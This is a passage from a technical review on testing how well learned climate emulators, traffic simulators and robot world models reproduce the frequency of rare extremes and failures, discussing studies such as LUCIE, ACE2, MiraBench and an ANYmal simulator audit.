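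In the running example, the model with a factor of 0.98 makes large events 115 times too rare in a long run. When it predicts only one step ahead from real states, it makes them about 10% too rare, and a check with ten independent events could easily miss an error that small.

The tests also score single moments, so they don't show how long a heatwave lasts or how events cluster over a season. Both affect the chance of an event during a run. The tests also can't reveal a slow drift in the simulator's climate, because each new forecast discards any drift that built up in the last one.

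A poor 15-day forecast also doesn't prove that the long-run frequency is wrong. A run can diverge from the real path, as in the doubling system, and still visit every region at the right rate. Checking the frequency requires letting the simulator run freely and counting the events.

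## Checking long free-running simulations against known frequencies

A climate emulator is a learned simulator of the atmosphere built to run for years. It may receive inputs such as sunlight and sea surface temperatures, but nothing corrects its weather after the start. Its weather soon becomes unrelated to the real weather on the same date, so we can only compare frequencies.

### Drawing and reading a return-period curve

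A return-period curve plots the size of an event against its return period. To draw one from a long run, take the largest value in each year and find the share q of years in which it exceeds a given size. Setting T to one year in the formula 1 − exp(−T/r) gives

r = −1/ln(1 − q).

If 10 of 1,000 simulated years exceed 40 °C, the return period of 40 °C is about 100 years. The analyst plots return period against temperature for both the simulation and the reference, and compares the two curves.

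The reference has to be long. A frequency estimated from N independent events has a relative error of about 1/√N, so measuring the frequency of a 100-year event to within 10% takes around 10,000 years of data. A 40-year record has only a 33% chance of containing such an event.

It helps to compare the curves both by size at a given return period and by return period at a given size, because a small error in size can mean a large error in frequency. Suppose each extra degree makes a yearly maximum 2.7 times rarer. If a simulator's curve is 0.7 °C below the reference, the gap is hard to see on a plot, but all the simulator's return periods are twice as long as they should be.

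### Errors in the mean, the spread and the shape of the tail

A wrong return period can come from a wrong average, a wrong standard deviation or a wrong tail shape. To separate them, let m and s be the simulator's mean and standard deviation, and μ and σ those of the reference. Replace each simulated value x with

x′ = μ + (σ/s)(x − m)

and draw the curve again. This removes errors in the mean and the spread, so any remaining gap, beyond sampling error, comes from the shape of the tail or from how events cluster in time.

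The table shows how rare large events become under each fault. The reference distribution is normal in the first two rows. In the third, it is a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail, while the simulator's distribution is normal with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Fault in the simulator | Events beyond 3 standard deviations | Events beyond 5 standard deviations | After the correction |
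|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too low by 0.2 standard deviations | 2 times too rare | 3 times too rare | right |
| Standard deviation 10% too small | 3 times too rare | 21 times too rare | right |
| Tail too light | 4 times too rare | 2,300 times too rare | unchanged |

A stable run with the right average climate can have either of the last two faults. In the running example, the model with a factor of 0.98 is stable and has the right mean but too little spread. Checking the standard deviation would reveal this problem, but not a light tail.

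Developers also tend to choose models by their averages. Guan, Arcomano and their co-authors chose among versions of LUCIE, a small climate emulator, by regularly running it freely for two simulated years late in training. They kept a new version only if its second-year average temperatures were closer to the reference, a test that does not favour versions with more accurate tails.

### LUCIE: good averages and too many extremes

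Guan, Arcomano and colleagues (2024) trained the LUCIE emulator on ten years of ERA5 and ran it 100 times for 100 years each. Its average temperatures differed from ERA5's by 0.73 °C (root-mean-square over the globe), less than half the error of SPEEDY, a simple physics-based model with the same grid.

They then compared return-period curves with 40 years of ERA5, four times the length of the training record. The curves agreed well for rainfall and surface pressure. For temperature, humidity and wind, LUCIE produced extremes too often. (In one passage they write that LUCIE overestimates *return periods*, which would mean the opposite, but in the discussion they state plainly that it overestimates the frequency.) The ERA5 curves for these three variables fell within the spread of the 100 runs, but the average of the runs did not match them. SPEEDY strongly underestimated extremes of temperature,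 wind and rainfall, and was further from ERA5 than LUCIE was for every variable except humidity.

So long rollouts do not always shrink toward typical outcomes, even when the training loss is a squared error, as it mostly was here. Part of the reason may be that Guan and colleagues made the 100 runs differ by adding a little random noise to the network's weights, so each run came from a slightly different model. Suppose half the models in the running example had a factor of 0.985 and half had 0.995. The average factor would be exactly right, but the pooled runs would contain about six times too many large events, because the 0.995 models add far more than the 0.985 models remove. Guan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but an analyst can do so by drawing a separate curve for each model before pooling the runs.

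LUCIE also produced events larger than any in its ten years of training data. Guan and colleagues warn that these may not be realistic, and say that 6-hour rainfall above 100 mm should not count as physically consistent.

### 10,560 simulated years and an 83-year record

In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) used ACE2, a larger emulator trained on ERA5. They ran it from 12 start dates, each time repeating the observed sea surface temperatures of 2001–2022 40 times in a row, for a total of 12 × 40 × 22 = 10,560 simulated years. Each 880-year run took about 36 hours on one graphics processor.

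In most grid cells of the contiguous United States, the largest daily rainfall and the highest temperature in the full ensemble exceeded the maxima in 83 years of ERA5. This rules out a hard cap at the local training maximum, but it is weak evidence about frequency, because an ensemble 127 times as long as the record should exceed it almost everywhere. If the yearly maxima have an exponential tail, the largest of n years lies about ln(n) tail scales above a typical year, which is 4.4 scales for 83 years and 9.3 for 10,560. A simulator with half the true tail scale would reach 4.6 true scales in 10,560 years, and so would still exceed the 83-year record in about half of all locations.

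A fairer test is to cut the long run into 83-year pieces and rank the ERA5 maximum among the maxima of the pieces. If the simulator is right, every rank is equally likely, so across many separate regions the ERA5 maximum should not rank near the top or bottom too often. Paciorek and Cooley made a rougher comparison of this kind and found that the maxima in their smallest ensemble broadly agreed with those in ERA5. But ACE2 had trained on most of those 83 years, so the agreement is only weak evidence of how well it simulates unfamiliar weather.

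In 56% of grid cells, the extreme-value distribution fitted to the simulated rainfall had an upper limit, whereas earlier studies usually found heavy tails with no limit. Paciorek and Cooley give two possible reasons. The earlier studies had shorter records, so they had to include less extreme rain in their fits, which can make a tail look heavier than it is. Alternatively, ACE2's tail may be lighter than the real one. Simulating more years with ACE2 can't show which explanation is right.

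The ensemble's 10,560 years of weather were simulated with the same 22 years of sea surface temperatures, repeated 480 times, so the ensemble can't include a flood that requires an ocean state outside those years.

### A test with a known answer

A long physics-based run can supply the missing reference. *Beyond the Unseen* (Wikner, Arcomano and colleagues, 2025) describes simulating about 100,000 years with PlaSim, a coarse physics-based climate model, training emulators on only 100 of those years, and comparing the return periods of extreme heatwaves in the emulators with those in PlaSim. PlaSim stands in for the real world, and the training data covers about as many years as our observational record.

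*Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather* (Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues, 2026) presents results from a 92,000-year reference and equally long emulator runs. Over that time, a 2,000-year event should occur about 46 times at each location, which is enough to estimate its frequency to within about 15%. The paper tests two network designs, one related to LUCIE's and one based on Pangu-Weather's.

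Both emulators stayed stable, had average errors of a few percent, and reproduced the main patterns of variability. Both also produced heatwaves well beyond any in their 100 years of training data. Their 100 hottest events over France looked dynamically similar to PlaSim's. However, the emulators' return periods could be wrong. The Pangu-based emulator consistently underestimated extremes, which Wikner and colleagues trace to *spectral bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn large-scale patterns better than fine detail. Both emulators also had seasonal biases, apparently because their inputs left out soil moisture.

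Correcting each emulator's mean and standard deviation, as in the formula above, improved the estimates considerably, which suggests that much of the error came from those two quantities and less from the shape of the tail. After such corrections, the emulators estimated return periods more accurately than extreme-value statistics did. This is encouraging for work with short records, because estimating a mean and standard deviation takes far less data than estimating a tail.

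But the record limits how accurate the correction can be. A hundred independent yearly values determine the standard deviation to within about 7%, if they follow a normal distribution. A standard deviation that is 7% too low still makes events beyond three standard deviations about half as frequent as they should be. PlaSim is also an easier case than the Earth, because its sea surface temperatures repeat every year and its climate doesn't change.

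### Finding where an error enters

Many studies check a long run by pooling the values from all grid points into one histogram. *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* (2025) compared 100-year emulator runs with PlaSim in this way. A pooled histogram can hide regional errors that cancel out, and its tail may depend on very few storms.

HiRO-ACEv2, from the Allen Institute for AI, emulates X-SHiELD, a physics-based model with a 3 km grid. A version of ACE2 simulates the global atmosphere at about 100 km, and a diffusion model then adds the fine detail. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* tests it in two modes. In the "perfect prediction" mode, the diffusion model receives coarse weather from X-SHiELD. In the free-running mode, it receives the emulator's own coarse weather from the last year of a ten-year run. An error that appears in both modes probably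 comes from the diffusion model, while one that appears only in the free run probably comes from the rollout.

In both modes, the distributions of rain, wind and pressure in 2023, a year withheld from training, closely followed X-SHiELD out to the 99.9999th percentile. The histograms pool the whole area between 65°S and 65°N, so the match is weak evidence about how often such weather would occur in any one town, where a one-in-a-million six-hour value has a return period of nearly 700 years. A year of maps for the whole area holds about 70 billion values, of which some 70,000 lie beyond the 99.9999th percentile. A 300 km wide patch of one storm contains about 10,000 grid cells, so a few storms could account for most of those 70,000 values.

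Comparing the free run with perfect prediction was most useful for Senj, a Croatian town known for its violent downslope wind, the bora. The simulated bora was about 15% too weak in the free run and almost as weak in perfect prediction, so improving the long rollout would not have helped.

Counting storms gives a better estimate of frequency than pooling grid cells. The table shows all tropical cyclones in ten years, sorted by their peak wind on the 100 km grid.

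| Peak wind | X-SHiELD | Free-running emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Below 18 m/s | 365 | 281 |
| Above 18 m/s | 388 | 409 |
| All cyclones | 753 | 690 |

The emulator produced too few weak cyclones. If storms arrive roughly at random, that shortfall is more than three times what chance would usually produce, while the surplus of strong cyclones is well within what chance would produce. Someone who checked only the total would have concluded that the emulator understates cyclone risk. The emulator was trained on nine of the ten years and received the same sea surface temperatures as X-SHiELD, so this tests whether it can reproduce a known climate.

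### Slow cycles that a six-hour loss barely touches

For *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator, ACE2*, Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues (2025) ran ACE2 and NeuralGCM 37 times each from 1980 into the 2020s. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations of large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for the rest. Both models reproduced fast variability well, including tropical waves and the way midlatitude storms interact with the jet stream.

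ACE2 and NeuralGCM did much worse on slow cycles. High above the equator, the wind reverses direction in a cycle of about 28 months. None of the ACE2 runs had a regular cycle, although the total range of their winds, 39–42 metres per second, was close to the real one. Most NeuralGCM runs settled into easterly winds and stayed there. Both models also lacked a clear 150-day cycle in the southern jet stream. Baxter and colleagues suspect that the training loss is responsible, because a 28-month cycle hardly changes the error of a forecast a few hours or days ahead. Coarse vertical resolution may also contribute, and many physics-based models have trouble with the same cycles.

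The benchmark did not measure extremes, but a missing cycle can affect them. Suppose damaging storms arrive at an average rate of 0.2 a year in one phase of a slow cycle and never in the other. A simulator without the cycle might produce them at a constant 0.1 a year. That is the right average, but the simulator would understate the chance of two storms in the same year by nearly half, which matters to insurers. A return-period curve drawn from yearly maxima would not show the error, so the analyst should also compare the number of events per year or per decade.

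### An unseen strength, or a known strength in a new place

The FourCastNet result that Zhang and colleagues cited comes from *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), by Sun, Hassanzadeh and co-authors. A *gray swan* is an event that is possible but absent from the record. Sun and colleagues trained one version of FourCastNet on all the ERA5 data for 1979–2015, and others on the same data with every Category 3 to 5 cyclone removed, either worldwide or from a single ocean basin. They then tested all versions on Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023.

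The version trained without strong cyclones from any basin could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. The versions trained without them from only one basin had some skill there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms in other basins. All versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, so an average score would not have revealed the difference.

The first result concerns *extrapolation*, or producing a strength that occurs nowhere in the training data. The second concerns what Sun and colleagues call *translocation*, or producing a strength that occurs in the training data, but only in other places. They also use translocation to explain the successful forecasts of Dubai's 2024 rainfall. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), GraphCast and AIFS forecast that rain up to eight days ahead,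 though it was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. Paciorek and Cooley compared each place only with its own record, so translocation could account for many of their record values too.

The PlaSim emulators went well beyond their training data, which seems to contradict the cyclone result. Both results could be right, because a model can do this when the same rule holds at every level, as in the running example. A heatwave may likewise arise from the same processes as milder ones, whereas a strong cyclone depends on feedbacks between wind, heat and moisture near its core that a model may not be able to learn from weak storms. No one has tested this explanation by withholding both kinds of event from the same model's training data. The cyclone study also started its forecasts from real weather, so it did not measure how often the model would create such storms.

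A successful withholding test does not always show how often a model would produce the withheld events. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a generative model of rainfall. Its developers removed 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then generated 32 versions of each from its initial rainfall, and many of these fell in the excluded range. But they also set the model to generate from an extreme-storm category. The result therefore shows that StormGen can generate such storms when given that category, but not how often it would generate them otherwise.

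In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used NeuralGCM to search for small changes to the atmosphere that would turn Hurricane Fiona of 2022 toward the US East Coast. The search found a storm with a central pressure of 919 hPa, lower than Hurricane Sandy's 940 hPa. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything close to it. Hakim and Agrawal state that their method does not give the probability of such a storm.

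### Matching crash rates in simulated traffic

Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem when they test software among simulated drivers. A network that imitates recorded driving has almost no crashes to learn from. Small errors in position can also accumulate until its cars collide far more often than real ones, so the uncorrected simulator may well produce too many rare events.

*Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (Yan et al., 2023) introduced a traffic simulator called NeuralNDE. One network predicts how all the vehicles move. If the predicted movements would cause a collision, a conflict critic accepts the collision with a certain probability. If the critic rejects the collision, a safety mapping network replaces the movements with safe ones. The paper reports realistic crash rates, types and severities, as well as realistic near misses and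 ordinary driving.

Suppose the first network alone causes a collision every 100 km, while real drivers crash every 10,000 km. Accepting 1% of the collisions gives the right rate, whether or not they resemble real ones. To the extent that the acceptance probabilities come from the crash record, the simulator matches that record because it was fitted to it. Near misses, or crashes at a junction not used for tuning, are better evidence. The right percentage also depends on the kinds of conflict the current drivers get into. If different drivers cause more near-head-on conflicts and fewer slow scrapes, accepting 1% may give the wrong rate.

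### When the reference is shorter than the return period

Often no long reference exists, and the observed record is too short to distinguish between very different estimates. Suppose one emulator gives a heatwave a return period of 200 years and another gives 2,000. The probability of seeing no such heatwave in 40 years is 82% under the first and 98% under the second, so a 40-year record without one is hardly evidence for either estimate over the other.

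Pooling regions can help. A hundred independent regions with 40 years each would contain about 20 such events under the first emulator and 2 under the second, a difference that is easy to detect. Real regions share heatwaves, so the effective number of independent regions is much smaller. The pooled test also checks the average over regions rather than the specific place where somebody plans to build. It is still worth running before trusting an emulator at any single location.

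An analyst can also train the same emulator design on a short slice of a long physics-based simulation, such as the PlaSim run, using as many years as the real record has, and measure its errors at the return period of interest. If the emulator is off by a factor of three there, an estimate for the real world should be treated as uncertain by at least that much. Repeating the test with a second physics-based model would show whether the error is stable enough to correct. A small error would show that the emulator can learn the tail of a simulated climate from a short record, but the real climate may have processes that the simulation lacks. Lancelin, Bouchet and colleagues (2026), in *Solving the lack of data issue for machine learning*, propose combining historical observations with climate-model output in a Bayesian estimate, so that both constrain the probability.

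Error bars on a huge ensemble measure only how precisely we know the emulator's own rainfall. For ACE2 rainfall with a return period of 10,000 years, Paciorek and Cooley found a standard error generally below 15%, and a larger ensemble would reduce it further. But an engineer designing a dam needs to know the real rainfall. Paciorek and Cooley make their estimates conditional on the emulator mimicking real weather well, which they consider difficult or impossible to check for the most extreme events.

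## Action-conditioned simulators that leave out failures

Unlike a climate emulator, a robot simulator responds to the actions of a policy that the user chooses. Those actions determine which states the simulator has to predict, which can include states that its training data barely cover. Many robot simulators are *optimistic*, meaning they predict success for actions that fail in the reference system.

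### Four ways to lose a failure

The simplest reason a simulator leaves out failures is that its training data contains few of them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MiraBench*, a benchmark for robot world models, that successful demonstrations dominate robot datasets, while failures are sparse, filtered out or absent. Suppose an action fails in 5% of real attempts, and the people who prepare the data delete nine out of ten failed recordings. Failures then make up about 0.5% of the remaining data, so a model that fits it perfectly understates the risk about tenfold. If they delete every failure, the model learns a risk of zero.

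A model may also ignore the action and show the usual outcome. Suppose the operators always took the same action π(x) in a given state x. For any predictor f(x, a), one can define a predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)) that ignores the action. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models Dream of Success* that both have the same error on the recorded data. Training on such data therefore does not directly push the model to learn the effects of other actions. It may still learn them from similar states in which the operators acted differently.

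Yang and colleagues describe the same problem as a strong *success prior*. They write the model's distribution over futures as proportional to

p_prior(future | scene) × p_residual(future | scene, action).

If the odds of success given the scene alone are 99 to 1, and a bad action reduces them by a factor of only 10, they are still 9.9 to 1. About 91% of sampled futures would then show the robot succeeding with an action that should fail.

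One can test whether a model uses its action inputs by giving it the wrong actions. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, shuffle the actions within a batch of recorded examples and measure how much the one-step error rises. If it rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.

A model that responds to actions can still make wrong predictions when a policy does something the recorded data doesn't cover. For example, if the data only shows a robot trotting and a new policy makes it turn sharply, the network has to extrapolate from the first step. This differs from compounding error, which can grow from tiny mistakes in familiar states. When the network extrapolates, it may predict falls that wouldn't happen as well as miss ones that would.

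Optimising a policy inside the simulator makes errors in the policy's favour much more likely to matter. Suppose each of 1,000 candidate policies really falls in 10% of episodes, and the simulator gets 990 of them right but wrongly shows no falls for the other ten. Its average fall rate across the candidates is 9.9%, very close to the true rate, but an optimiser seeking the fewest falls will choose one of the ten every time. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) warn in *Robotic World Model* that policy training can exploit a model's inaccuracies in this way.

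Each cause calls for different data. Recording failures helps with the first cause, but a model that ignores actions needs training data that shows different actions from the same starting state. When a policy goes outside the recorded data, the developer needs to gather new data with that policy. When an optimiser exploits the model, one new batch may not be enough, because the optimiser can then exploit another error. The algorithm of Li and colleagues therefore repeatedly runs the current policy in the real system or a physics simulator, retrains the model on the results, and improves the policy inside the model. Another approach trains the simulator against the policy, to make it pessimistic where the policy would otherwise gain.

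### A hidden cause

Complete records can also mislead if the operators acted on information that the model never receives. Suppose a risky action fails 1% of the time in good conditions and 50% of the time in bad ones, and conditions are bad 10% of the time. Experienced operators can tell which conditions they face and use the action only in good ones. The dataset records the action and the outcome but not the conditions.

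A model trained on this data learns that the action fails 1% of the time. A new policy that always takes the action fails far more often, at a rate of

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 5.9%.

| | Failure rate per use | Chance of at least one failure in 20 independent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Operators, and the model trained on their data | 1% | 18% |
| Policy that always acts | 5.9% | 70% |

The model has correctly learned how often the action fails when operators choose it, but the user needs to know how often it fails when the policy chooses it. Held-out data from the same operators would confirm the 1%, and more of their data would only estimate that same rate more precisely. A search for rarely tried actions would also miss the problem, because the action is common in the record.

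The table assumes that conditions are drawn anew for each use. If they stayed the same for all 20 uses, the policy's average failure rate would still be 5.9%, but its chance of at least one failure would be 26%. As in the running example, the risk over a run depends on how failures cluster.

The best remedy is to record the conditions and include some attempts made in bad ones. If nobody can measure the conditions, the operators can toss a coin to decide whether to act, which makes the recorded failure rate 5.9%. On a real robot, they would need a safe place to do this. A few exceptions to their usual practice would not be enough, because if they also acted on 2% of the occasions when conditions were bad, the model would learn a failure rate of only about 1.1%.

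### Mistaking luck for control

A related error is to treat chance as something that the agent controls. It can happen even when the simulator is perfect.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut, which earns 10 points half the time and otherwise ends in a fall worth 0, or the long way round, which always earns 8. The long way is better on average, by 8 points to 5. If we train a sequence model on whole trajectories, including states, actions and scores, and then request a trajectory that scores 10, the model returns the shortcut followed by a success, because every trajectory in the data with that score took the shortcut. Conditioning on a high score selects actions that occur with that score, even when other actions score better on average.

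A planner that samples several futures for each action and keeps the best one makes the same error, because the robot can't choose which future it gets. With ten samples of the shortcut, the chance that at least one ends well is 99.9%, so the planner will nearly always find a future in which the robot stays upright.

To avoid this, the analyst has to fix the policy first, resample the random part of the simulation for each rollout, and average over all the rollouts, including the bad ones. The policy may react to what it observes during a rollout, since a real robot can too.

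### The ANYmal audit

The fall rates at the start of the introduction come from an audit in which several of these mechanisms appear together. It was an audit of Li and colleagues' simulator, a neural network that predicts the next state of a four-legged ANYmal D robot from its last 32 states and joint commands. They trained policies inside it on 100-step rollouts and report that the policies worked on real ANYmal and humanoid robots with little loss of performance.

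Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt this simulator from the released code in a preprint that nobody has yet reproduced. The only public data were the 10,000 rows of trotting without a fall. Singh trained on eight of the ten recorded episodes, which gave 7,991 transitions, or 0.13% of the six million that the original developers report for pretraining.

He then trained one policy in the released simulator and one in each of three rebuilt versions. In their own training simulators, the three policies from the rebuilt versions earned average rewards of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, and the policy from the released simulator earned 2.07. In the physics model, those three fell in every episode and the policy from the released simulator fell in 10% of episodes, so choosing by simulated reward would have selected a policy that always fell.

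To find out why, Singh started the rebuilt simulators from real histories that led to a fall within 0.2 seconds, and they predicted the fall in only 0–12% of cases. This is the test for a missing transition described in the introduction, and the result suggests that the rebuilt simulators lacked most falls rather than sampling them too rarely. When tested on eight such falls by its own policy, the released simulator missed all of them, even though its developers had far more data.

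The failed policies' imagined states and joint commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the original developers' released policy. For the policy trained in the released simulator, the ratio was 1.9. Singh attributes the failed policies' distance to model exploitation, and the high simulated rewards support that interpretation. But only 12.8% of the walking speeds and turning rates requested during policy training were close to any in the recording, so the requests, rather than the optimiser, may explain some of the distance.

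The simulator's uncertainty estimate was meant to guard against this. The network has five output heads that make separate predictions, and a follow-up version subtracts their disagreement from the policy's reward. In the released simulator, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but it greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated normal forecast. The released simulator may have trained on the test episodes, so these figures may make its uncertainty estimate look better than it is.

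The disagreement would have to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps to cover 68% of outcomes, so no single penalty weight can correct it at every horizon. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon, which largely corrected the one-sigma coverage. At two sigma and 100 steps, coverage was still 84% instead of 95%, because the errors had heavy tails. The disagreement can help decide where to collect more data, but it shouldn't be used to calculate the probability of a fall.

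Each head also predicts a random spread for its own output, and the training loss drives this spread to zero. The loss draws a sample from the predicted distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and takes its squared distance from the real value y. On average this is

(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is smallest at σ = 0 whatever the data. Unlike the CRPS, it contains no term that rewards spread. One step ahead, the predicted standard deviation in the released simulator was 1,827 times smaller than the actual error. The simulator looks probabilistic in its code, but its rollouts contain almost no randomness.

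One rebuilt simulator was pessimistic. Singh trained this five-head version on the same recording, and it predicted a fall in every imagined episode by about step 17. Of the two policies trained in it, one stood still in the physics model and the other fell in every episode. A simulator trained on a recording without falls can therefore predict either too few falls or too many.

Adding failures to the training data didn't make the simulated fall rate accurate either. Singh generated six million transitions in the physics model, a quarter of them with earlier policies that often fell, and trained new simulators on them. The original developers' policy, which almost never fell in the physics model, fell in 15.5% of imagined episodes in one of these simulators and in 26.6% when the simulator had twice as much training. He attributes part of the error to his own design mistakes, including far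 too few passes over the data.

Ordinary accuracy tests were poor predictors of whether a simulator would produce a policy that could walk. In another experiment, he fine-tuned the released simulator on data from the physics model and tested policies from 18 of the resulting copies. All 18 copies had lower errors than the original at one and eight steps, yet 13 produced policies that mostly failed to walk. He ranked the simulators much better by running the original developers' policy in each one and measuring how well it followed its commands. Counting that policy's simulated falls did not help, because they were too rare in every copy.

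A low fall rate alone can also be misleading. Policies from two heavily compressed copies of the simulator never fell in the physics model because they never moved. The fall count for a walking robot should therefore come with a measure of whether it walked.

The audit covers one robot with one gait. The rebuilt simulators show how poor the results can be when the recording is small and contains no failures, but they are not evidence that the policies of Li and colleagues, trained with far more data, fall often on real robots.

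### Giving a model actions that should fail

Many newer robot simulators generate video, so one can test whether a viewer would see a success or a failure. Yang and colleagues keep the starting image and change a successful sequence of actions so that it should fail. The robot may grip too weakly, release the object too early, let it slip while carrying it, shake at contact, tilt its wrist or overshoot the object. For models that take written instructions, the team describes the same mistakes in words.

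They tested 12 model configurations and used vision-language models to judge the videos, with judgments that matched those of human annotators more than 85% of the time. The *failure preservation* score is the share of cases in which the tested model showed a failure after an action that should fail, so it equals 100% minus the optimism rate.

| Model | Task completion with normal actions | Failure preservation |
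|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 48.7% |
| The same model after more training on one robot's data | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 12.8% |
| The same model after more training on one robot's data | 92% | 12.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 35.9% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58% | 87.2% |

Extra training on mostly successful data made the smaller DreamDojo model far better at completing tasks but worse at showing failures. The larger model did no better at showing failures. Kling completed every task under normal instructions, but it also showed success under most bad instructions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models lack data linking actions to outcomes, and that neither size nor visual quality makes up for this.

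The test sets seem to be small. All but one of the failure preservation scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 videos per model. The drop from 48.7% to 23.1% would then be from 19 videos to 9. Chance would not usually produce a drop that large, but with so few videos the size of the effect is uncertain.

The difference between the two columns also doesn't measure how well a model distinguishes good actions from bad ones. The larger DreamDojo model completed 18% of tasks with normal actions, but showed success after 87% of bad actions by the other measure. The columns must therefore reflect different standards of success or different kinds of episode.

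A more serious concern is that the altered actions may not actually fail. Yang and colleagues infer the failure from basic physics, but a robot may recover from a small slip or a slight tilt. Xu and colleagues applied the same six types of change at various strengths and ran the altered sequences in a physics simulator. In their main test set, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. They used different tasks and strengths, so the labels in MiraBench could still be correct. But their result shows that researchers need to execute an altered action before counting a predicted success as an error.

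### Where success turns into failure

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) let the policy react to the simulator's images, as it would in real use. They ran the same policies in seven learned simulators and in a reference, either a physics simulator or a real humanoid robot.

One of their tests concerns sharp drops in a policy's success rate. In RoboTwin, a physics simulator of two-armed robots, they moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. They kept 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, and measured these reference rates again with new random seeds. Then they ran the learned simulators under both conditions in each pair.

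In 400 of the 420 comparisons (seven models on 60 pairs each), or 95.2%, the learned simulator understated the change in success rate. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the real success rate from 100% to 0%. Two of the learned simulators showed a drop of 20 percentage points, one showed no change, and four showed an improvement.

These results measure the change in success rate, not the failure rate itself. A simulator in which the policy always fails would also understate every change, so an understated change doesn't show that a simulator is optimistic. Zhang and colleagues also selected pairs where the *reference* changes sharply, and ran the learned simulators only there. A simulator with an equally sharp drop one or two steps away would show little change at the chosen pair. Running the learned simulators over the whole range would reveal whether they lack the drop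 or put it in the wrong place.

Either error is serious for someone who wants to know whether a policy is safe at a particular bottle angle. But if the bottle could start at any angle, a slightly displaced drop might hardly change the total failure rate, while a missing drop would leave out a whole class of failures.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how the policies failed. They separated planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. In the learned simulators, the frequencies of these types of failure were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, while two sets of runs in the physics simulator differed by about 6. In a task of ranking blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference episodes. In DreamDojo, it failed while grasping that block in only 6% of episodes and while placing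 it in 46%.

A simulator that replaces dropped objects with wrong choices may have roughly the right overall failure rate and still be useless if drops are the event of interest. The reference therefore needs a separate count of drops.

### How far data coverage explains the errors

Hansen and Wang argue that most of these faults come from gaps in the training data. They use *hallucination* for a rollout that looks plausible but departs from the real dynamics. To find out where this happens, they trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks. They describe three forms of hallucination, in which the model represents the scene incorrectly before predicting anything, fails to respond to the action, or produces an impossible event during the rollout, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a goal in Pong.

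They then tested three warning signs that need no recorded future:

- how much a predicted state changes when the model turns it into an image and back;
- how much the prediction moves during the last stages of removing noise;
- how much predictions differ when only the starting noise changes.

After adjustment for the amount of motion in the scene, the rank correlation between each sign and the rollout error was about 0.8 in absolute value. On the four tasks where the first sign was mapped, it was highest in rarely visited states.

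A correlation with coverage doesn't prove that poor coverage is the cause, since rarely visited states may also be harder to predict. Their training experiment is better evidence. The original data contained many more frames from long tasks than from short ones, so they retrained the model, sampling all tasks equally. The ratio of the error with shuffled actions to the error with correct actions rose by 0.29, which means the model relied more on the action. When they used equal sampling only for the image encoder, the ratio rose by just 0.02.

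They also used the model to search for its own weak spots. They had it rank possible action sequences by the first warning sign, then carried out the highest-ranked one in the real environment to produce new training data. After retraining on 50 such episodes for each of ten new tasks, planning with the model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.276. With 50 episodes of either expert or human play instead, it scored 0.362. Episodes of random actions gave only 0.228, so adding more data was not enough by itself. Each score is based on three test episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

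Poor coverage does not explain every error in an estimated probability. In the hidden-cause example, the record covers the action well, but the learned failure rate is still wrong. The warning signs might not appear in that case, because nothing in the record would make the model's 1% estimate uncertain. Hansen and Wang measured image errors and planning scores, not the frequency of failures.

Rebalancing the data by outcome can distort the failure rate that the simulator learns. If a developer includes each failed example ten times, an action that truly fails 1% of the time appears to fail 9% of the time. Sampling some states or actions more often does not cause this problem, because it leaves the failure rate for a given state and action unchanged. Anyone who enriches the data with failures should record how they chose them, so that they can correct the distortion.

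### Repairing a simulator with verified outcomes

Xu and colleagues propose a way to repair an existing simulator without changing its design or its loss. Their method, CureWM, has four steps:

1. Take a successful demonstration and choose a moment to intervene, such as the grasp.
2. Keep every action before that moment, and alter the later ones at several levels of severity.
3. Execute each altered sequence in a physics simulator or on a real robot, and record whether it succeeds.
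4. Retrain the simulator on the failures and the surviving successes, together with the original data.

The second step gives the model examples of different actions taken in the same situation, and the third avoids the need to guess which actions fail. After this training, a predictor that ignores the action can no longer fit the data as well as one that uses it.

Checking whether the repair works requires at least three measures. *Optimism* here means the share of failing sequences to which the model gives a success value above 0.5. *False alarms* are the share of successful sequences to which it gives 0.5 or less. *Discrimination*, which statisticians call the AUROC, is the chance that a random successful sequence gets a higher value than a random failing one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

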